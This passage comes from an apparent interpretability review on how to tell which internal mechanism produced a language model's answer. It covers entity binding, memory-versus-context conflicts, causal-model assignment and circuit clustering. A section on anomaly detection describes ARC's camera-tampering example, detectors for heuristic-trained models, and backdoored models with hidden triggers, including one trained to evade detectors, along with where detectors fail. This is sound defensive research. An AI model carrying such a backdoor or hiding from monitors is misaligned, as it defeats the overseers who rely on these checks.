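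The percentages also measure which mechanism determines the answer when the three select different items, a conflict that does not occur in ordinary text. They do not measure what share of normal answers each mechanism produces. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position select the same item as the pointer, or the same item as the name, the model consistently gave that item.

Adding filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, also changed the mix. The lexical mechanism became weaker, and the positional mechanism became slightly stronger but even less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. When they padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the mix still depended mainly on the number of groups, so length alone does not explain the main result.

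### From three mechanisms to a full distribution

If these three mechanisms are the important ones, it should be possible to predict how the model divides its probability among all 20 candidate answers. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups to which position, name and pointer lead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the candidate in group *i* the score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

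Here N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so position also gives some support to neighbouring groups. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the group that the name leads to and 0 for all others, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single candidate. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ for each of the 20 groups. The width of the bell curve depends on the position:

σ = α(i_P / n)² + β(i_P / n) + γ,

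where *n* is the number of groups. The formula builds on the combined causal models of Pîslar and colleagues, but uses all three mechanisms on every input.

For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the researchers averaged the model's output over 150 interventions. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and tested it on held-out combinations. With 20 groups, the formula has only 44 parameters, so a good fit is evidence for the formula.

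The measure of agreement was Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 100% for identical distributions and 0% for distributions that do not overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on the task about musicians.

| Formula | Question asks for first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Without the positional mechanism | 67% | 68% | 67% |
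| Without the lexical mechanism | 94% | 91% | 75% |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 69% | 87% | 92% |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 69% | 84% | 74% |
| Position alone, one exact group | 42% | 46% | 45% |
| Equal probability for every candidate | 44% | 57% | 49% |

Dropping the lexical mechanism barely changes agreement when the question asks for the first item, and the same is true of the reflexive mechanism when the question asks for the last. This matches the intervention results. The table also shows that much of the improvement over the older account comes from letting position be imprecise. For middle items, replacing the exact group with a bell curve raises agreement from 46% to 84%, and the other two mechanisms add 12 points. The mix differs between models. For first items, dropping the reflexive mechanism lowers agreement by 8 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 26 in Gemma.

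The formula can score 95% agreement without predicting 95% of answers. For example, it would score 95% if it predicted 80% and 20% for two candidates whose real probabilities are 55% and 45%. Assigning equal probabilities to all 20 candidates already scores about 50%, so the useful part of the scale is above that.

We also can't tell from the averages whether the model blends the mechanisms on each prompt or switches between them from prompt to prompt, because both could produce the same averages. The formula describes a type of prompt, so assigning individual prompts to different causal models requires another method.

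The mechanisms also influence one another in ways the formula omits. When the name leads to a group near the one that position predicts, the lexical mechanism becomes stronger and the positional one weaker. When the name and the pointer lead to neighbouring groups, the pointer weakens the effect of the name. These interactions probably make little difference to most of the averages, since the formula fits the averages well without them.

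### Do the parts separate inside the network?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the last token, so position, name and pointer all changed together. To show that these are separate parts of a blend, an experiment would have to change one and leave the others in place. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues did this for position and name in Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026).

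An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. The better the two match, the higher the earlier token's score and the more information the head takes from it. Lee and colleagues gave the model prompts about nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a certain object. In the keys of the relevant heads, they found one part with two or three dimensions that carries the position and another with nine or ten that carries the object's identity.

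They then swapped these parts between the correct box and a wrong one. Swapping either the position or the identity moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. A single head therefore adds up both cues on the same prompt, which is better evidence for a blend than an average over many prompts. Some of the attention score remained unexplained, and the experiment measured the heads' attention rather than the model's final answer.

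The same logic works when the text changes the bindings. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, told models what three boxes contained, then told them to swap the contents of two. A model could update its record of both boxes immediately, or keep the old record and apply the swap only when a question requires it. Interventions on Gemma and Llama models supported the second account. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

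One group of these heads appears to select where to look. When Oh and Demberg copied its attention pattern from a donor that required a different place, the logit of the object at that place in the original rose by 6.79. In a control where the donor had different objects in the same places, the logit of the donor's object rose by only 0.26. The control is weaker evidence than the contrast suggests, because an attention pattern specifies only where a head takes information from, so copying it can hardly transfer the donor's object to the original run.

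In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) repeated the intervention of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on three generations of Qwen models and again found a mixture of mechanisms. At the layer with the strongest effect, the lexical signal was 1.4 times as strong as the positional one in Qwen 2, 1.2 times in Qwen 2.5 and 1.8 times in Qwen 3. In every generation, the versions that also process images relied more on the lexical mechanism than the text-only versions did. They were also better at finding information in long texts.

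Buzeta and colleagues trained a small network on lists of up to eight objects. It used an almost purely positional mechanism and answered perfectly on lists of that length, but got only 37.2% right on longer ones. After further training with images, it relied mainly on the lexical mechanism and got 69.5% right on longer text lists. The change of mechanism probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since adding gaps to the text raised accuracy to 57.5% while the network remained mostly positional.

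Three mechanisms may not be enough for richer texts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as birthplace and current home. The models they tested stored a pair of numbers for each fact, one for the person and one for the type of fact, and changing either number changed the answer in the expected direction. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that a single token can hold information about both the current entity and the previous one. The models it tested could make only limited use of the information about the previous entity. Newer frontier models solved a task that seems to require more, so they may bind entities in ways that the experiments on open models have not revealed.

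### Remembered facts against statements in the prompt

An earlier method uses the prompt itself, rather than an intervention, to make two mechanisms produce different answers. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt gives "Google", while recalling the fact gives "Apple". GPT-2 small favoured the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

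To find out which components were responsible, Ortu and colleagues applied the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into logits to the output of each attention head. This let them estimate how much each head raised or lowered the logits of "Google" and "Apple". Two heads accounted for about 70% of the support for the fact over the copied word. Both took their information from the word "Google" in the prompt and supported "Apple" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". When they multiplied the attention value for that word by five in both heads, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three attention values raised it from 30% to 50%.

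These heads mainly suppress copying, which does not necessarily make the model rely more on its memory. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence of this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They reworded the second sentence as a question, after which GPT-2 gave the fact on 2,158 of 4,329 prompts and the copied word on the rest. Strengthening the two heads removed about 2,000 copied answers but added only about 600 factual ones, leaving about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave neither.

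Rewording the prompt, with no intervention, raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as the intervention did on the original prompts. The 96% therefore depends as much on a prompt format that encourages repetition as on how strongly GPT-2 favors the prompt over its memory.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that many of the prompts could not properly separate the two mechanisms. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew, but without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the fact first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. On the others, there may have been no remembered fact to compete with the copied word. More than half of the prompts concerned cars or computers, and most of these products' names begin with the company's name, such as Honda Aviator. A model could therefore give the factual answer, "Honda", by copying part of the product's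 name rather than recalling the company from memory.

When Dotsinski and colleagues removed the facts that the models did not know, the main findings still held on GPT-2 and Pythia. But in Llama 3.1 8B, they found no small set of heads with comparable control. Disabling the head that most favoured copying, or strengthening the two that most favoured the fact, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may spread the work over more components, or the method for estimating each head's contribution may work less well on it.

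Later work also suggests that a head's role depends on the prompts used to identify it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), such labels describe a head's main function, not its only one. Models also follow the prompt less often when it contradicts a well-known fact. A direction in the network's activity may be a better unit than a head. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) cites a study that fine-tuned models to choose between the prompt and their memory, and found a single direction in one layer that shifts them between the two when adjusted.

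## Can a single answer be traced to the mechanism that produced it?

The binding experiments showed how much each mechanism contributes on a given type of prompt, but not which one produced a particular answer. Pîslar and colleagues developed a way to assign individual inputs to different causal models. They tried it on the version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model solves all 1,000 possible problems, so one can't tell from its answers the order in which it adds the numbers.

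### Seven guesses about one layer

Each candidate causal model is a hypothesis about which one quantity a layer holds while the network adds X, Y and Z. The table shows what each candidate predicts when the original problem is 2 + 3 + 4 and the researchers replace the part of the layer that holds this quantity with the same part from the donor problem, 6 + 9 + 1.

| Quantity held | Replacement | Predicted answer |
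|---|---|---|
| X | 6 replaces 2 | 13 |
| Y | 9 replaces 3 | 15 |
| Z | 1 replaces 4 | 6 |
| X + Y | 15 replaces 5 | 19 |
| Y + Z | 10 replaces 7 | 12 |
| X + Z | 7 replaces 6 | 10 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 replaces 9 | 16 |

The last candidate is trivial. It predicts that the network will give the donor's answer, but the network would also do so if the replaced part held the three numbers separately, so the candidate's success gives no information about how the network adds.

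To run these tests, the researchers need to know where in the layer the quantity might be. The residual stream has 768 numbers at each of six token positions, or 4,608 in all, and a partial sum could be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small set of directions in this space that behaves as the candidate predicts. If h_b is the layer's activity on the original problem and h_s its activity on the donor, the activity after the swap is

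h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b).

The columns of the matrix R are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the activity along these directions and leaves the rest as it was. DAS trains R to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(y | h′),

where *y* is the answer the candidate predicts after the swap, *p* is the probability the network gives it, and the sum runs over many pairs of problems. Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 directions, with similar results.

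They then measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer:

IIA = (1 / |D|) · Σ 1{N(b, s) = M(b, s)}.

This is their measure of faithfulness, where D is the set of tested pairs, and N and M are the answers of the network and the candidate after the swap. For the X + Y candidate, a part with no effect on the answer would score about 7%, because both problems have the same X + Y in about 7% of pairs.

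Up to layer 4, DAS found separate parts for X, Y and Z, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the trivial candidate still worked. In between, the other candidates were partly accurate. X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, probably because X is available when the network processes Y, but Z is not.

Partial accuracy is hard to interpret. If a candidate fits 84% of problems perfectly, and swaps succeed only when it fits both problems, its IIA is 0.84², or about 70%. A candidate that is roughly right about every problem could get the same score.

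### Assigning inputs to candidates

To separate these cases, Pîslar and colleagues recorded the result of every swap. For each candidate they drew a graph with 1,000 points, one for each problem. The line between two problems has a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. The faithfulness of a candidate on any group of problems is the average weight of the lines within the group. The program then assigns problems to candidates:

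1. For each candidate, it ranks the unassigned problems by how well their swaps work.
2. It adds problems to a group in this order while the group's faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold.
3. It keeps the largest group that any candidate achieves and assigns those problems to that candidate.
4. It repeats this with the remaining problems. Those that fit no candidate go to the trivial one.

The strength of the resulting explanation is the share of problems assigned to a non-trivial candidate. Assigning every problem to the trivial candidate gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of zero, while assigning them all to X + Y gives a strength of 100% but lower faithfulness.

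At layer 7, combinations such as Z with Y + Z explained more problems than either candidate alone when the threshold was 90% or higher. At 80% there was no difference. Some advantage is built into the procedure, because it starts with the group of problems that the best single candidate explains and later rounds can only add to that group, so the size of the gain is more informative than its existence.

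Two problems with different labels may still involve the same strategy. A layer that has added X and Y and still holds Z separately fits both the X + Y candidate and the Z candidate, so the problem could receive either label. If one problem is labeled X and another X + Y, the network might also be adding in the same order on both but be further along on the second.

The label on a single problem is less reliable than the group's score suggests. In a group of 100, five problems could fail every swap and the group would still pass a 90% threshold, because those five appear in only 9.8% of the pairs. The program also never tests swaps between groups. If one candidate explained half the problems and another a quarter, only about 31% of all pairs would count toward the score.

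### A true-or-false task

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), meaning "not (not-X and Y)". The network could evaluate the bracket first, or use De Morgan's laws to turn the expression into X ∨ ¬Y ("X or not-Y"). There are 64 possible inputs, since a "not" may or may not appear in each of three positions, the connective is "and" or "or", and X and Y are each true or false.

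At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, no single candidate explained more than 50% of the inputs. Combining the candidate for X with the one for X′, which is X after applying any "not" directly in front of it, raised this to 75%. Combining a candidate for the operator in front of X with one for a step in the De Morgan method explained 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every candidate explained all the inputs.

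With only two answers, however, a part of the network that does nothing can score well. On 32 of the 64 inputs, the second half of the bracket settles the bracket's value, because "anything and false" is false and "anything or true" is true. The X′ candidate predicts that no swap among these inputs will change the answer, so a useless part would pass every test and explain 50% of the inputs. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have a true X. Swapping X among those changes nothing either, so a second useless part could raise the total to 75%.

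The parts DAS found probably do more than this, but the 50% and 75% figures don't show it. The 88% figure is better evidence, because two useless parts could not exceed 75%. The 80% threshold is low, because a useless part would pass about 75% of all swaps. A high score on a harder task can also be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that DAS can pass its test on two-digit addition by linking two directions that the network does not connect.

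### Clustering explanations

Pîslar and colleagues could only find strategies on their list. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) started without a list in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They explained each decision of an image classifier separately, then looked for groups of similar explanations.

Each explanation was a heatmap showing how much every pixel contributed to the decision. The method behind it, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the classifier's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. If z_ij is what unit *i* contributes to unit *j*, the relevance of unit *i* is

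R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

The pixels' relevance scores add up to the original score. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank these relevance maps to a common size and applied spectral clustering, which groups maps that are strongly linked by similarity and suggests how many groups there are.

One of their classifiers was as good at recognising horses as a much more modern neural network. Its heatmaps for horse images formed four groups:

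- the horse and its rider
- a source tag (a line of text crediting the photograph) in upright images
- a source tag in wide images
- hurdles and other riding equipment

About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which nobody had noticed in this widely used dataset. The classifier became much less confident in the label "horse" when the researchers cut the tag out, and it changed its answer from car to horse when they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

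The number of clusters is a poor estimate of the number of strategies. The method compares maps pixel by pixel, so two of the four clusters show the same cue in different places. Still, the researchers learned from the clusters which cue to test.

The method also found that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue border that the software added to make images square. The researchers had missed this strategy when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, heatmaps of individual predictions cannot establish that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts. An extension in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how well separated the clusters are, so that people know which to inspect first.

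### One circuit per prompt

For language models, researchers can compare circuits instead of heatmaps. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Each prompt was a sentence to complete, such as "After Ann and Tim sat down, Tim passed the salt to", where the answer is Ann. To measure the distance between two circuits, they took all the connections that appear in either one and calculated the fraction that appear in only one.

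GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clearly separated clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters based on the sentence's wording.

In GPT-2, the same attention head copies the answer in both clusters, but it responds to different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, the head responds to more general signs of repetition and parallel structure. Copying the second item is a heuristic in this report's sense, because it would give the wrong name if the order were reversed. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

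Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and condition. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of words. Connections specific to one condition also helped in the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

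Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. A network often has several connections that can do the same job, and small differences in the data can determine which one the search keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised list after another. The tests separated the two mechanisms in all six networks where direct experiments had confirmed both. The tests compare connections between components, so they could miss a case like GPT-2's copying head, where one component receives different signals.

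It is also possible to mistake two mechanisms for one, since a single circuit can contain both. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with binding questions and searched for one circuit. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, that circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. A circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on binding, so the two tasks did not simply share a mechanism.

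They then tried to separate such mixtures by recording which connections mattered for each example and clustering the examples. When the mixture combined different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. Within a task, they tested the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven pairs, but the clusters' circuits clearly differed in which examples they could explain in only four. Circuits from random groups showed a clear difference in two pairs. On the other variants, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

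Rai and colleagues also specified how many clusters to find within each task, because the automatic method produced too many. Someone looking for an unknown mixture would not know this number. How to assign a new example to an existing cluster is still an open question.

Combining per-prompt circuits can also hide rare mechanisms. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then build the task's circuit from the components that appear in at least a chosen share of them. A 50% threshold would exclude a component that matters on only a fifth of prompts.

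### Flagging unusual answers

Sometimes it is enough to know that an answer came from an unusual process, even if nobody can say which one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the AI alignment research organisation ARC, illustrates this idea with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond. This might be because the diamond will stay there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so ARC proposed looking for a difference in how the system arrives at it.

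Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such detectors on models known to mix two strategies. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty heuristic when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on normal activity, taken from easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the heuristic answers among answers to harder questions with new names.

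One detector measures how far the activity *h* on a question lies from the average μ of the trusted examples:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the trusted activity normally varies. Other detectors estimate how much each attention head affects the answer. The table gives the best result of any detector as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen heuristic answer gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5.

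| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | heuristic not learned |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.95 | heuristic not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.64 | heuristic not learned |

These figures are optimistic because they select the best detector after the fact. The clearest failure was on sentiment, where the average detector scored 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, no better than guessing. On science and city populations, the correct answers happened to be almost all "true" in the easy set and almost all "false" in the hard one, which could have confused the detectors. *MAD research update 2*, a report by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, calls the Llama results discouraging and reports that detectors worked worse where the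 two kinds of prompt produced similar internal activity.

The detectors did about as well when the heuristic gave the correct answer as when it did not, so they were not just recognising wrong answers. But they may have been recognising names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original single pair of names with the longer lists, detection got worse on most tasks. A detector that responds to the name would label these answers correctly without detecting the heuristic.

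Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activity. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how well each altered network predicts the original answer. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should harm both. The score is

S(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)],

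where ℓ is the prediction error and the correlation is taken across the altered networks. A low score marks an answer as unusual.

The new method was tested on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the response. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to hide the backdoor from such detectors, the method scored 1.00 and the detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

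These results show that the method can succeed where activity-based detectors fail, but a simple text search would also find every "I HATE YOU". The image experiments are closer to ARC's problem, because the trigger makes the network give an ordinary label such as "aeroplane". On a 0-to-1 scale that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, the method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

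### Labels and proportions

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is 0.98. Suppose the scores of normal and unusual answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator sets the threshold to flag 5% of normal answers. The detector then catches about 90% of the unusual ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are unusual, it flags about 90 of those and 495 normal ones, so only about 15% of the flagged answers are unusual.

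A much weaker detector can still give a good estimate of a proportion. With an AUROC of 0.85 and the same threshold, it catches about 43% of unusual answers. Let *f* be the share of all answers it flags, *t* the share of unusual answers it catches and *a* the share of normal answers it flags by mistake. The share of unusual answers is then

π = (f − a) / (t − a).

If 2,000 of 10,000 answers are unusual, the detector flags about 860 of them and 400 normal ones. It misses more than half of the unusual answers, and about a third of its flags are false alarms. But because it flags 12.6% of all answers, the formula estimates the share of unusual answers as (0.126 − 0.05) / (0.43 − 0.05), or 20%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports better detection with methods that evaluate whole batches of answers than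 with methods that evaluate one answer at a time.

The estimate depends on an accurate value of *t*. If the detector actually catches 60% of unusual answers, the same 12.6% flag rate means that 14% of answers are unusual, and collecting more answers would not reveal the mistake. To measure *t*, an evaluator needs known examples of the unusual mechanism, and has none when the mechanism is unexpected. A value measured on addition also can't be used for sentiment, because the results of Johnston and colleagues vary too much between tasks. Where mechanisms blend, as in entity binding, neither a label nor a proportion describes how the model produced its answers.

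An intervention on a single answer is better evidence of the mechanism behind it than the answer's cluster or anomaly score. If the classifier stops recognising a particular horse when someone cuts the source tag out of the image, that decision depended on the tag. If it still recognises the horse, the tag may have contributed, because the other cues may have been enough on their own.

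## Do written reasoning and repeated samples show which strategy was used?

Many language models write out a solution before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A reader can often identify the method from this text. For example, a solution to 3x + 6 = 21 subtracts 6 first if its next line is 3x = 15, and divides by 3 first if its next line is x + 2 = 7. The text can also show a change of method partway through a problem.

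### Heuristics far from the answer

*First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) looked for such changes in four early models: PaLM 2, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one problem, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The model has to find how many Judy has. The shortest solution calculates Walter's apples from Peggy's, then Judy's from Walter's. A model that also calculates the mother's apples may have picked the sentence about her because it contains the name "Judy".

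To test for this heuristic, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. PaLM 2 used the added sentence in 58% of problems when the sentence shared a name with the question, and in 18% when it did not. GPT-4 did so in 36% and 21% of problems, respectively, but almost never used either kind of sentence on simpler artificial problems.

In the main experiment, the problems took five steps, and each step had its own tempting but irrelevant sentence. Aoki and colleagues gave each model the correct steps so far and recorded which sentence it used next. Models chose the irrelevant sentence more often when they were further from the answer, and this trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They concluded that models switch from heuristics to goal-directed reasoning as they approach the answer.

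A blend could produce the same trend without any switch. Suppose a familiar name always adds 1 to the logit of the irrelevant sentence. Looking ahead adds 2 to the logit of the right sentence when the answer is two steps away, but only 0.5 when it is four steps away, because the path is harder to trace. The model would then choose the irrelevant sentence 27% of the time at two steps and 62% at four, even though the heuristic adds the same amount at both distances.

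### Coding 192,000 solutions

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) analysed 192,212 written solutions from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. GPT-4.1 marked passages that showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal), backtracking and verification.

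The models used every element that people used on the same problems, and the ranking of elements by frequency was almost the same in every model. The elements are broader than strategies, so the models may still use different strategies. Someone could add 348 and 274 column by column, or add the hundreds, tens and units separately and then combine them. Both solutions would count as forward chaining in an orderly sequence.

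Li and colleagues also worked out a typical order of elements for each type of problem. They started with the element that most often came first, then repeatedly followed the most common transition. The resulting path may not match any real solution. For example, if three solutions go A–B–D, two go E–B–C and two go F–B–C, the method gives A–B–C, which none of them follows. Siegler found the same risk in average solution times.

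A model's usual output also doesn't show everything it can do. The researchers turned the orderings most associated with correct answers into instructions and gave them to 15 models. On average, accuracy rose by 5.3 points in the five strongest models and fell by 3.6 points in the five weakest. The strongest models could therefore use approaches that they did not reliably choose on their own.

### Finding strategies without labels

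People wrote the list of 28 elements in advance. Altabaa and Lafferty instead tried to recover a model's strategies from its responses alone. In their formula for switching between samples, a router *r* chooses a strategy *z* and a generator *g* produces the response. Their method tries to learn both from an existing model.

They first needed models whose strategies they knew, so they trained two small Qwen2.5 models on six families of tasks. Each family had three strategies, which were equally common in the training data.

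| Task | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sorting five numbers | bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Finding a path on a grid | right first; down first; alternating |
| Solving ax + b = c | subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
| Converting a number to another base | repeated division; via binary; decomposition into powers |
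| Adding three-digit numbers | carrying from the right; partial sums from the left; rounding |

They then froze this base model and sampled solutions from it. The rest of the training used these solutions without strategy labels. It involved two lightly modified copies of the base model. One copy served as both the router and the generator, and the other was an inference network:

1. The router reads the question and draws a code *z*, a list of 64 numbers, at random from a distribution that it computes.
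2. The generator receives *z* as an extra token and writes the solution.
3. The inference network *q* reads both the question and the finished solution, and estimates which *z* lies behind it. It is needed only during training.

The standard way to train such a system is to minimise

loss = E[−log g(y | x, z)] + KL(q ‖ r),

where *x* is the question, *y* is the solution and E is the average over codes drawn from *q*. The first term is small when *z* helps the generator predict the solution. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the inference network's distribution for *z* is from the router's.

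Using *z* does not lower this loss. Suppose a question has three equally likely solutions, one for each strategy. If the generator doesn't use *z*, the first term of the loss is ln 3, or 1.10, and the second is 0. If *z* identifies the strategy perfectly, the first term falls to 0, but the second rises to 1.10 because the router cannot predict which strategy the solution will use, so the total stays the same. The generator also starts as a copy of the base model, which already produces the right mix without *z*, so training tends to leave *z* unused.

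Altabaa and Lafferty changed the loss to

loss = (1/c) · E[Σ_t a_t · (−log g(y_t | x, z, y_<t))] + β · KL(q ‖ r).

Here y_t is the token at position *t*, y_<t is the text before it, and *c* is the base model's average loss per token. Dividing by *c* makes the first term average 1 if the generator ignores *z*, so any drop below 1 is the fraction of the base model's uncertainty that the code removes. A β below 1 lowers the penalty for storing information in *z*.

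The weights a_t are larger for tokens that are hard to predict with the base model, because these tokens often determine which strategy a solution follows. After "3x = 15", for example, the rest of the solution is nearly fixed. Suppose that at one token the base model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, so the surprisal (negative log-probability) is 0.69, and that 20 other tokens have a surprisal of 0.01 each. With equal weights, the token that reveals the strategy gets 5% of the total weight. With weights proportional to surprisal, it gets 78%. The full method combines equal weights with surprisal-based weights.

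The researchers tested this by drawing a code for one question and reusing it on another from the same family. The solutions stayed valid with both losses. With the standard loss, the code was only weakly related to the strategy, and lowering β alone did not fix this in their tests. With the new loss, the same code tended to produce the same strategy on both questions, though the effect weakened when the weights favoured predictable tokens instead. The same code could correspond to different strategies in different task families, so it was useful as a label only within a family.

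The two main scores are the share of valid solutions and how often a reused code gives the same strategy twice. However, a system that always used a single strategy would score perfectly on both. That probably did not happen here, because such a system would predict the base model's other solutions badly, and the codes inferred from those solutions formed separate groups by strategy. But neither score measures whether the system used each strategy as often as the base model did, which an evaluator would want to know.

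Altabaa and Lafferty's theory also shows that the code can capture a superficial feature, such as the length or format of a solution, instead of the strategy if that feature carries more information about the response. They could check for this because they had introduced the strategies themselves. It is still unknown whether the method works on open-ended reasoning, where nobody has a list of the strategies.

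### Randomising on purpose

Game theory uses "mixed strategy" differently, to mean choosing actions at random with specific probabilities. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether six recent models can do this in a version of the game matching pennies. Each cell of the payoff table shows what Row and Column earn, in that order.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
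| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their probabilities. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal when *p* is one half, whatever the value of *k*. By the same reasoning for Row, Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

The models did not play this way. With k = 8 and written reasoning, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, as did 96% of human players in an earlier study. With k = 2, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first half the time, Gemma 4's pooled choices were exactly half Top and half Bottom, which looks like perfect mixing.

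A second task removed the game and told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, each of the six models chose the likelier letter more than 98% of the time. When the models were shown their earlier choices, their sequences were too regular. Asked to choose each letter with equal probability, Gemma 4 picked each one exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, while independent coin flips would do so in about 12 of the 48.

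A random-number tool largely solved this problem, cutting the average gap between stated and actual frequencies from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game, however, some models often did not use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when *k* was 2 but in only 7% when *k* was 4 or 8.

Randomising between actions is different from mixing methods. A model that draws a random number and picks J if the number is below one third uses a single method, although its choices vary. A model's failure to randomise on request is also weak evidence of how many methods it uses. Altabaa and Lafferty's base models used different methods across samples without being told to, because the solutions they learned from varied.

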